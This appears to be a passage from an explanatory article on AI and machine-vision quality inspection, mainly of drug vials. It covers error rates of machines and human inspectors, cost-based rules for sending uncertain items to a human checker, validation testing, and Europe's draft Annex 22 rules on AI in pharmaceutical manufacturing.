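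With a trained model, nobody has to write these rules. Engineers collect pictures of bubbles, particles, glare and cracks, and people label them. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model can combine many weak clues, such as the sharpness of an edge and the brightness around it. It still can't tell a bubble from a particle if they look identical in the pictures or if the people who labelled them confused the two.

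A model can also learn from good items alone, which helps because a well-run factory produces few defective ones. Ferrari and colleagues trained theirs on 2.8 million small images from 782 good strips of vials. The model compresses each image into 64 numbers and redraws it from them. Because it was trained only on normal vials, with their bubbles and droplets, it redraws those well and defects badly. In one example, it redrew a burn mark as a bubble, so the burn stood out when the software compared the two images. On a test set of 261 strips, the system correctly classified 96–97% of both the good and the defective ones.

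This approach can catch a defect that nobody has seen before, but it can also reject a harmless oddity, such as a droplet in an unusual place. The model has learned only what is usual, so people still have to decide which unusual features matter.

### A robot arm for produce

*AI-Based Material Quality Control Measures*, a 2023 case study by the European Union's agency for safety at work (EU-OSHA), describes a system that automatically removes substandard fruit or vegetables. Its developer has fewer than 50 employees in Sweden and Norway and builds automation for other firms. The AI assesses the produce from camera images, using features such as shine, and a robot arm removes items that fail the standard. The system works much faster than people can.

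The case study concludes that the system could in theory replace workers entirely, since it does both the judging and the lifting. But full automation is a large investment, so in some plants people and robots sort side by side. A person can still supervise the machine.

Sorting by hand is mentally and physically demanding. The robot takes over some of that work but brings new risks. Sensors slow or stop the arm when someone comes close, and where that isn't safe enough, the company separates workers from the robot completely. Workers may also feel stressed beside a machine that sorts much faster than they do, though the company doesn't regard this as a primary risk.

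All of this information comes from the system's supplier. The case study includes no customer accounts or error rates, so it doesn't show whether the machine sorts better than the people it might replace.

The company also says that the system keeps learning by itself after its initial training. That could help with produce, whose appearance changes with the season, but it makes an error rate measured in spring less informative in autumn. Drug makers have more reason to avoid continued learning. *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products* (2023) recommends freezing the model before testing it, so that the production line uses the same version that passed the test.

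### Medicine vials and syringes

In Bioprocess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025), Jorge Delgado of the drug company Amgen says that, by some estimates, older inspection systems reject up to 20% of acceptable products, and sometimes more. Manufacturers often tolerate this because stricter settings also catch more defects. Delgado says deep learning has let Amgen catch more defects while rejecting fewer good products. Amgen uses it alongside the older rules, which still work well for simple checks, such as a solution's colour.

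Delgado gives no measured rates for Amgen's lines. PROCESS Worldwide's *Syntegon Validates First AI-Equipped Visual Inspection System in Production Line* reports a claim by Amgen's supplier, Syntegon, that AI raised particle detection by 70% and cut false detections by 60% at one station of an Amgen syringe line. If the 70% is a relative increase, the older software detected at most 59% of the particles there, since 1.7 times 59% is about 100%. Bubbles stuck to the stoppers made inspection difficult at this station, so other stations would probably gain less.

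Thermo Fisher Scientific, which makes drugs for other companies, claims in the trade magazine The Medicine Maker that combining inspectors with an AI model cut the false reject rate at its plant in Monza, Italy, by 84%. It says this also saved about 60 hours of labour per batch. The 84% is hard to interpret without the starting rate. It could mean a fall from 20% to 3.2%, which would greatly increase a plant's output, or from 1% to 0.16%.

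*Vision Inspection Using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence*, published by ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, describes early experiments at a drug company in more detail. The team wanted a model to sort pictures of vials that an existing machine had ejected into true defects and false rejects. The first model classified only 8 of 37 false rejects that were not in its training set as good. After the team added more varied pictures to the training set, including some that were hard to classify, the retrained model recognised 24 of the 37, or 65%.

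With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 80%. All 37 vials were good, so a model that called every vial good would have scored 37 out of 37, and the test couldn't measure how many defective vials the retrained model would have passed.

The training labels help explain why the model still rejected a third of these good vials. People had checked about 2,500 of the training pictures, but the existing machine had labelled another 17,300. That machine rejected too many good vials, and the model partly learned to do the same.

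AstraZeneca reduced false rejects by changing how vials were transported to the plant. Pathak (2025), in *Hard Lessons In Parenteral Automatic Visual Inspection*, describes two of the company's antibody drugs that had to go in oversized vials because of supply problems. When the machine spun a vial, the small amount of thin liquid formed a deep whirlpool and rose up the glass, out of view of the usual particle detectors. The plant switched to cameras, but these also detected scratches on the glass, which led to false rejects.

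Pathak's team found that most of the scratches were there before the vials reached the filling line. Cartons had been sliding on their pallets, and a foam block that held them in place reduced the damage. The foam was apparently the simple solution that cut false rejects roughly in half. A better model might have learned to ignore harmless scratches, but the foam also left the plant with fewer scratched vials.

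### How often human inspectors are wrong

Human inspectors, the usual alternative to machines, also make many mistakes. For *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See had 82 inspectors from US nuclear weapons plants examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly more than the industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. At those rates, inspectors checking 1,000 parts, 20 of them defective, would catch 17 of the defective parts and discard 343 good ones.

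*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) puts typical human error rates at 20% to 30%, though very simple accept-or-reject tasks can have rates as low as about one in a thousand. It also reports that inspectors usually miss defects more often than they raise false alarms. The weapons inspectors may have been unusually cautious because of what their parts were for.

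Some defects are barely visible to the naked eye. Gassenbauer cites a detection rate of about 4% for a 50-micrometre particle, half the thickness of a sheet of paper, in a small vial of clear liquid.

People still beat the machine by a wide margin in Jambon and colleagues' hospital study. Three trained pharmacy technicians made no mistakes on 16 vials, whether they worked by hand or used a device that spun and magnified the vials for them. The automatic machine inspected each vial 30 times:

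| Vial size | Glass or stopper fragments missed | Fibres missed | Clean vials rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ml | 0 of 90 | 34 of 60 | 20 of 90 |
| 10 ml | 90 of 90 | 52 of 60 | 38 of 90 |

The technicians had an advantage because their training used the same collection of vials as the test, but the machine's results are still poor. The machine found every fragment in the large vials and none in the small ones. The researchers suspect that spinning didn't lift the particles into the camera's view properly. A buyer who saw only the fragment test on large vials would have thought the machine was perfect.

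Human mistakes also get into trained models through the labels. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* reports that people find only 50–80% of defective machined products, even when they inspect every item. If a factory trains a model on their judgments, many of the pictures labelled "good" show defects. *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) shows mathematically that a model's estimates depend partly on the share of wrong labels, and that inspection becomes less effective once this share passes a limit.

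As with the hazelnuts, wrong labels distort a model's measured accuracy. In *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025), most of the apparent false alarms were faint defects that inspectors had missed. The system also missed 6 of the 96 samples that people had marked as defective. A factory that compares a new machine with its inspectors' records should therefore have someone re-examine the items on which the two disagree.

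### How the sorter fails

**New materials.** A machine can start rejecting good items when a supplier makes a change that people don't notice. Pathak found that vials of nominally the same type from different factories varied slightly in the curve of the neck and the thickness of the glass near the base. The cameras detected differences that inspectors couldn't see, and false rejects rose. The problem is harder for the gearbox line in Italy, which can build about 250 configurations from around 2,500 components and may have to assemble a gearbox for which there are no past data to compare.

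A fading lamp or sunlight from a newly opened door changes every picture, and taking more pictures under the same light may not help much. *Integration of Machine Vision and PLC-Based Control for Scalable Quality Inspection* (Maślanka, Jancarczyk and Rysinski, 2025) describes a test platform where the controller checked three consecutive results before acting, which cut false classifications by 28%. If 5% of single results were wrong and the errors were independent, a majority vote of three would cut errors by about 85%. The much smaller reduction on the platform suggests that many errors came from something that was the same in every picture. The paper lists sensitivity to lighting among the system's limitations.

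**Rare defects.** Bosch's training set for the needle's sealing end has 1,099 pictures of delamination but only 27 of faulty grinding at the neck. It has no pictures of defects that haven't appeared yet. Missing pictures can also cause false alarms. Roming and colleagues made their training pictures by pasting cut-out objects onto a background, and left out tiny wood shavings because placing them took too long. The model then made false detections on shavings in real pictures until the researchers added examples of them.

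Drug makers have people inspect a sample of the accepted units to catch unknown defects, because people are better than machines at noticing unexpected problems. According to *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects*, the number of defects allowed in the sample depends on how serious they are. However, a sample can easily miss a rare defect. If one accepted vial in 1,000 has a new kind of crack, a sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of containing one.

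If a line's only ejector is a piston and it jams, nothing reaches the reject bin and someone will probably notice. A blocked air nozzle is harder to spot on a machine that has many of them. The belt in Roming and colleagues' experiment is 700 mm wide, so each of the 128 nozzles covers a strip of about 5 mm. If one is blocked, small unwanted pieces in that strip stay in the product, but the total number of rejects falls by less than 1%, which looks like ordinary variation. Sending a few marked test pieces down each part of the belt would reveal the fault.

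A blocked nozzle also won't show up in the model's accuracy figures, so the plant has to measure the products coming off the line as well as the software's decisions.

### The work that remains

See and colleagues point out that automating the search for defects can turn an active inspector into a passive supervisor, who watches the machine and occasionally checks its accuracy. Bainbridge found that people lose concentration in this kind of job. It makes more sense to give the remaining staff work that the sorter can't do.

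Much of that work is labelling. When ISPE's team needed better training data, someone had to decide which ejected vials were actually good. This takes skill, because a defective vial can look perfect in a picture taken from the wrong side. Delgado says mislabelling such pictures trains the model incorrectly, and he expects new jobs for people who label pictures, train models and maintain the systems. Cameras, lamps and ejectors also need regular cleaning and repair.

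Delgado also expects people to keep inspecting products made in small numbers, because training and maintaining a model may cost more than it saves. French hospital pharmacies, for instance, make sterile preparations in batches of fewer than 300 units. Plants still need people to do some checks during production and to classify certain defects.

These jobs may employ fewer people than inspection did. If Thermo Fisher's figure is right, each batch at Monza needs about 60 fewer hours of work. Former inspectors may also lack the training to maintain a model.

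Finding out why defects or false rejects occur, known as root-cause analysis, may be the most valuable work left for people. ISPE's team used AI to group pictures of ejected products by type, so that engineers could compare batches and trace a problem to a process or a supplier. The software can show that scratches have become more common, but a person still has to check how the cartons are packed.

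## How a factory judges whether the sorter may run without a person

While engineers look for the cause of false rejects, the plant has to decide what to do with the vials in the reject bin. It can scrap them without a second inspection, which makes the process fully automated, or pay someone to check them again.

### An illustrative batch of vials

A plant fills 100,000 vials, and 1,000 of them are defective. The machine catches 99% of the defective vials and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. So 10 defective vials get through, and the reject bin holds 2,970 vials, of which 990 are defective and 1,980 are good. A good vial is worth €10. A human check costs €0.50 per vial. The checker gets one vial in ten wrong, whether it is good or defective, and her mistakes are independent of the machine's.

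The plant could scrap all the rejects (A), have her recheck all of them (B), or have her recheck only the 800 that the machine classified with the least confidence (C). Of those 800, 740 are good and 60 are defective.

| Option | Escapes | Good vials lost | Cost, leaving out escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Scrap all rejects | 10 | 1,980 | €19,800 |
| B. Recheck all rejects | 109 | 198 | €3,465 |
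| C. Recheck 800 uncertain rejects | 16 | 1,314 | €13,540 |

Under B, the checker rescues 1,782 good vials but also releases 99 of the 990 defective ones. Under C, she rescues 666 good vials and releases 6 defective ones.

The cheapest option depends on what an escape costs. Moving from B to C costs €10,075 more and prevents 93 escapes, or about €108 each. Moving from C to A costs another €6,260 and prevents 6 more, or about €1,043 each. B is therefore cheapest if an escape costs less than about €108, C if it costs between €108 and €1,043, and A if it costs more.

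If an escape costs €500, the total is €21,540 for C, €24,800 for A and €57,965 for B. A manager who chose B as the cautious option would pay more than twice as much as one who scrapped every reject.

Assigning the same cost to every defective vial the sorter misses is crude, since a scratched vial might lead to a complaint while a glass fragment might injure a patient. If the machine records why it rejected each vial, the plant can scrap every vial with a suspected fragment and have a person recheck those rejected for scratches.

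### Why rechecking rejects can't prevent an escape

The checker sees only rejects, so she can't stop the 10 defective vials that the machine accepted. However skilled she is, she can't reduce the number of defective vials that get through, and she will increase it if she passes one that the machine rejected.

If the inspector checked all 100,000 vials without the machine, she would miss 100 defective ones. That is fewer than the 109 that escape under B, where each defective vial has two chances to get through. But she would also throw away 9,900 good vials, and her time would cost €50,000, so the machine is still well worth having.

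To prevent escapes, she would have to recheck all 97,030 accepted vials, which would cost €48,515. She would catch 9 of the 10 defective vials but also wrongly discard 9,702 good ones worth €97,020. Each escape caught would therefore cost about €16,171, mostly because of the discarded good vials. A plant might pay that much to keep glass out of a patient's vein, but it should first find out whether a second camera could catch the defective vials for less.

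### Which vials to send to a person

If the machine can estimate the probability *p* that a vial is defective, the plant can choose the cheapest action for each vial. Let *G* be the value of a good vial, *E* the cost of an escape, *R* the cost of a review, *m* the share of defective vials the checker misses, and *f* the share of good vials she wrongly rejects.

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
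| Reject | (1 − *p*)*G* |
| Accept | *pE* |
| Review | *R* + *pmE* + (1 − *p*)*fG* |

If the machine is wrong, rejecting a vial wastes a good one, and accepting it lets a defective one escape. A review always takes the checker's time, and she can still make either mistake. The deferral rule is to choose whichever of the three actions has the smallest expected loss.

Comparing the costs in pairs gives two limits. A review is cheaper than accepting when

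*p* > (*R* + *fG*) / ((1 − *m*)*E* + *fG*)

and cheaper than rejecting when

*p* < ((1 − *f*)*G* − *R*) / ((1 − *f*)*G* + *mE*)

With *E* at €500 and the other figures from the example, the lower limit is 1.5/451, or about 0.3%, and the upper limit is 8.5/59, or about 14.4%. The machine should accept vials whose chance of being defective is below the lower limit, reject those above the upper limit, and send the rest to the checker. For a vial with a 5% chance of being defective, accepting would cost €25 on average, rejecting €9.50 and a review €3.95.

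The same formulas give the break-even prices in the batch example. Of the 800 uncertain rejects, 7.5% are defective, and reviewing them saves money only if an escape costs less than €1,043. About 43% of the other 2,170 rejects are defective, and the limit for reviewing them is €108. Only about 0.01% of the accepted vials are defective, so rechecking them all saves money only if an escape costs more than €16,171.

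Without a checker, the plant should reject any vial with a *p* above *G*/(*G* + *E*), or about 2%. This threshold lies inside the review band, so the checker should also see some vials that the machine would otherwise have accepted, which lets her prevent escapes. If 500 of the accepted vials looked doubtful and contained 5 of the 10 escapes, rechecking only those 500 would cost about €166 per escape caught.

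When an escape costs more, the whole band moves down. At €10,000 per escape, it runs from about 0.02% to 0.8%, and the machine should scrap any vial more likely to be defective than that without human review, because a person who is wrong one time in ten is too unreliable to release it when a mistake costs that much.

The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which gives the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to answer. Engineers call this a "reject option". A "reject" here is an item the system declines to classify, like the vials that go to the checker. In the simplest case, all errors are equally bad and a refusal is a fraction *t* as bad as an error. The system should then refuse whenever the probability of its most likely answer is below 1 − *t*. If a refusal is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should answer only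 when it is at least 90% sure. The rule for the vials differs because one kind of error is worse than the other and the person who takes over can also be wrong.

The rule works only if *p* is a real probability. Many models produce scores between 0 and 1 that aren't probabilities, so the plant has to check that about 5 in 100 vials scored at 5% are defective. It has to repeat the check if the process changes, because a worse batch of glass, for example, raises the chance that a vial with any given score is defective.

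The checker may also do worse on the vials that confuse the machine. If she got 30% of the 800 uncertain vials wrong instead of 10%, option C would beat scrapping everything only if an escape cost less than about €266, so at €500 the plant would do better without her.

### Testing the machine against inspectors

The example so far assumes that the machine catches 99% of defects, but a real plant would have to show this. Makers of injectable drugs usually start with the Knapp test, which Julius Knapp and colleagues developed around 1980. In BioPharm International's *Visual Inspection* (2021), Davide Luisari of the machine maker Bonfiglioli Engineering explains that to pass, the machine has to find defective products at least as often as human inspectors do in a fixed time, under controlled lighting and against a controlled background.

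Several inspectors examine the same set of numbered vials many times, which gives each vial a rejection rate. The vials they reject at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone". The machine then inspects the same set repeatedly, and its average rejection rate in that zone must be at least as high as the inspectors' average.

Repeating the inspections makes sense because the same inspector may catch a faint particle in the morning and miss it in the afternoon. John Shabushnig, a consultant, tells BioPharm International that people often wrongly believe inspection removes every visible defect. He calls both human and machine inspection "probabilistic" and says many defects will never have a 100% chance of being detected.

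But the average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose inspectors reject the three vials in a reject zone 75%, 90% and 100% of the time, which averages about 88%. A machine that rejects the same vials 100%, 100% and 70% of the time averages 90% and passes, even though it misses the third vial's defect 30% of the time and inspectors always catch it. The plant should check each kind of defect separately. It also has to compare false rejects, because a machine that rejected everything would get a perfect score in the reject zone.

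The Knapp test also depends on how good the inspectors are. Defects that people rarely see, such as 50-micrometre particles, never enter the reject zone, so the machine can pass without finding any of them. A plant can reasonably use the test to check whether replacing its inspectors will make inspection worse, but the test doesn't measure how many defective vials will reach patients.

*Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products* argues that the existing ways of qualifying inspection machines also work for trained models, as long as engineers freeze the model first. Most of its writers work for drug makers or suppliers of inspection technology, who would gain from not having to run new kinds of tests. Still, the argument is sound for the vials tested, since the test compares verdicts regardless of how the machine reached them. For vials that weren't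 in the test, an engineer can read a fixed rule and work out how it will treat a new stopper. This is much harder with a trained model, so its test set has to cover more variations.

### Why 299 defective samples

The plant can test the detection rate directly by running known defective vials through the machine and counting the misses. If the machine catches exactly 99% of defects, the chance that it catches *n* in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which is 5.004% for 298 vials and 4.95% for 299. A machine that catches 99% or less would therefore catch all 299 less than 5% of the time. If the machine misses none of the 299, the plant has shown 99% detection "with 95% confidence".

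The machine in the example catches exactly 99%, so it would fail this test about 95% of the time. Even one that catches 99.9% would fail about one time in four. The manufacturer therefore has to build a machine considerably better than the figure it wants to prove. A plant that wants to allow one miss needs 473 samples.

The Bosch system caught all 104 defective injector needles, which by this calculation would support a detection rate of at least about 97.2%. A perfect score on only 27 samples, the number of pictures of one rare grinding fault in the system's training set, would support a minimum of just 89.5%.

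The samples have to be different vials. Photographing one cracked vial 299 times shows how consistently the machine detects that crack, but almost nothing about how well it detects others. The defects in the samples also need to resemble those the line produces. If staff make the test set by dropping large fibres into good vials, the machine may pass easily and then miss faint ones in production.

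A plant that adds a checker has to test the machine and the checker together. Under option B, the two together catch only 89.1% of defects, so a certificate showing that the machine alone reached 99% would be misleading. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines), Drapeau (2026) recommends a similar approach for people who work with AI. He compares it to the way sterile plants test a filling line, where staff carry out all their usual tasks but fill the containers with a growth medium instead of the drug. The result applies to the room and the people together.

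### What Europe's draft rules would require

European regulators want to write many of these checks into a new part of the GMP guidelines. The draft, *Annex 22*, comes from inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of medicines inspectorates from many countries. It is unrelated to Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns decisions about people. The draft covers AI in "critical" uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, and this includes a machine that decides which vials to ship.

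| Clause | What the draft asks for | What a vial plant would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A frozen model that gives the same output for the same input | Stop the model learning before the final test |
| 3.1–3.2 | A description of all common and rare inputs, in subgroups where relevant | List the vial types, sites and kinds of defect |
| 4.3 | Acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the old process | Measure how well its present inspection works |
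| 5.2 | Enough test data overall and in each subgroup | Collect 299 samples of each kind of defect if it wants to show 99% for each |
| 6.4 | Test objects that nobody used for training | Find new defective vials instead of taking new pictures of old ones |
| 9.2 | Consideration of an "undecided" output when confidence is very low | Give doubtful vials somewhere to go |
| 10.1 | An evaluation of every change, including changes to the objects inspected | Decide whether vials from a new glass supplier call for a new test |
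| 10.3–10.4 | Regular monitoring of performance and of drift in the inputs | Watch for fading lamps and unfamiliar vials |

A frozen, deterministic model can still pass a vial in the morning and reject it in the afternoon, because two photographs of the same vial are never quite identical. The draft requires identical outputs only for identical inputs, so meeting that requirement doesn't replace repeated inspections of the same vials.

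Clause 4.3 is hard to meet because, according to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. It is also unclear what counts as a decrease in error when one kind falls and the other rises. A plant that moved from option B to option A would cut escapes from 109 to 10 but raise false rejects from 198 good vials to 1,980. Forbidding this would be odd, since the guidelines exist to protect patients, but the draft has no rule for which measure takes priority.

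In its comments, ISPE (2025), the society of pharmaceutical engineers, objected instead that using AI may change the process so much that it can't be compared directly with the old one. ISPE suggested comparing the model only with the procedure or tests it replaces.

The wording on undecided outputs doesn't quite fit the deferral rule. If a machine gives a vial a 1% chance of being defective, its confidence that the vial is good is 99%, which isn't "very low". But a person should still check the vial when letting a defective one through costs €500. The plant should therefore base its limits on the costs of the two errors and the checker's reliability.

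### Testing the model less and the person more

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 cover models that inform a human decision. If the plant has tested such a model less thoroughly, the description of its intended use should set out the operator's responsibility. The plant should monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process" and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk and on how well the plant has tested the model, a person may have to review every output.

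In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari calls this a trade, in which a company can test the model less if it makes the reviewer a documented part of the process. He thinks showing that a person reviews consistently is harder than testing software, because most teams have had much less practice at it.

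For a vial sorter, the trade is usually a bad one. The sorter's outputs include the vials it accepts, so reviewing every output means returning to manual inspection of all 100,000 vials, which costs €50,000 a batch. If someone checked only the rejects, nobody would check the vials that a poorly tested model accepted. Collecting several hundred defective vials for a proper test is a nuisance, but the plant doesn't have to repeat it for every batch. The trade makes more sense for a model that drafts a few reports a week, because an expert has time to check each one against the facts.

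ISPE thinks clause 10.5 is too prescriptive and could discourage companies from using machine learning. It points out that automatic monitoring can flag anomalies, so experts need to review only those. This would save a lot of work with a well-tested model, but a company with a poorly tested model would be relying on the monitor to catch the model's errors, and would have to test the monitor instead.

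### When every approval looked reasonable

Bhandari also describes a case in which careful review of individual decisions failed. A European drug company used an AI tool to classify deviations, the reports staff write when something departs from the approved procedure. The tool read the description, asked the person a few questions, and proposed a risk level and corrective action. The quality team had to approve every classification, and each one looked plausible.

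During a periodic review, the company and Bhandari compared several months of results by site. The model had rated every deviation at one site as low or medium risk, but some should have been rated high. It was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When the model didn't find terms from its training data, such as "sterile", it scored the deviation low or medium. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data wasn't used in training.

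The approvers could have stopped the error, but they missed it because a rating of "medium" for one torn carton is believable, and they had no reason to compare it with the last fifty. Counting the high-risk ratings would have been enough to reveal a possible error. If 20% of deviations are normally high risk, the chance of seeing none in 30 is about 0.1%. A packaging site might really have fewer serious deviations than a sterile one, so the count can't prove an error, but the company can use it to decide where to look.

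Bhandari's case illustrates why the draft calls for monitoring over time as well as human review, and for companies to describe the inputs they have tested a model on. But a single case from a consultant can't show how common the problem is, and Bhandari gives no figures for how many deviations the tool misjudged.

A vial plant can look for similar patterns by comparing reject rates between suppliers, cameras and shifts. The overall reject rate alone doesn't show whether the machine is missing more defects or the batch has fewer of them. If a smeared lens cut detection in the example from 99% to 50%, the machine would reject 2,480 vials instead of 2,970. If the lens was clean but the batch had only half as many defects, it would reject 2,485. A manager who saw the reject rate drop could easily conclude that filling had improved while 500 defective vials went out. To tell the two situations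 apart, the plant has to keep sending known defective vials through the machine.

### The dispute over generative AI

The most disputed part of the draft excludes generative AI, including large language models (LLMs), from critical uses. These models generate text or other content, and their output can vary even when the input is the same. The draft would allow them in non-critical work if qualified staff were responsible for checking that the output was suitable.

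ISPE wants regulators to allow generative models, and models that keep learning, in critical uses if the company can justify them through risk management. It argues that excluding them outright would hold back innovation. It also objects to classing uses only as critical or non-critical, because risk comes in degrees. As an alternative to the usual accuracy figures, it proposes measures such as the Brier score, which shows how well a model's predicted probabilities match what happens.

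Drapeau points out that drug makers already manage one highly variable component, people, by training them, monitoring them and giving them defined responsibilities. He sees four harder problems with LLMs. A drug maker can't prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. A model can assign a high probability to the next word of a false statement, so it may not output "undecided" when it should. And if the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier can change it without the drug maker noticing.

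Variable answers alone are a weak reason to exclude LLMs, since a plant can run each test case many times, as the Knapp test already does with inspectors. Unannounced changes to a model are a much better reason, because earlier test results may no longer apply. But a company can avoid such changes by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, so they justify requiring control over the version, not excluding every LLM.

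Regulators are reconsidering the rules, and EMA held a two-day expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the workshop's questions. One was how reliably guardrails, or automatic safeguards around a model, can stop invented data. Another was whether some critical decisions would remain unsafe to automate under any combination of guardrails and human oversight. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters would decide whether the text could focus on a model's impact and how to reduce its risks, instead of on whether the model is deterministic.

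The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. In February 2026, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. By June, publication had slipped to early 2027 (EMA, *Final Minutes*, 2026). Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online, so its wording could change.

The outcome will matter less to a plant that sorts vials than to one that wants an LLM to investigate deviations. The draft already covers frozen image classifiers, and their makers can test them with real vials. A plant that installed one now would still be wise to measure its inspectors' error rates before they move to other work, because that baseline would be hard to reconstruct later.
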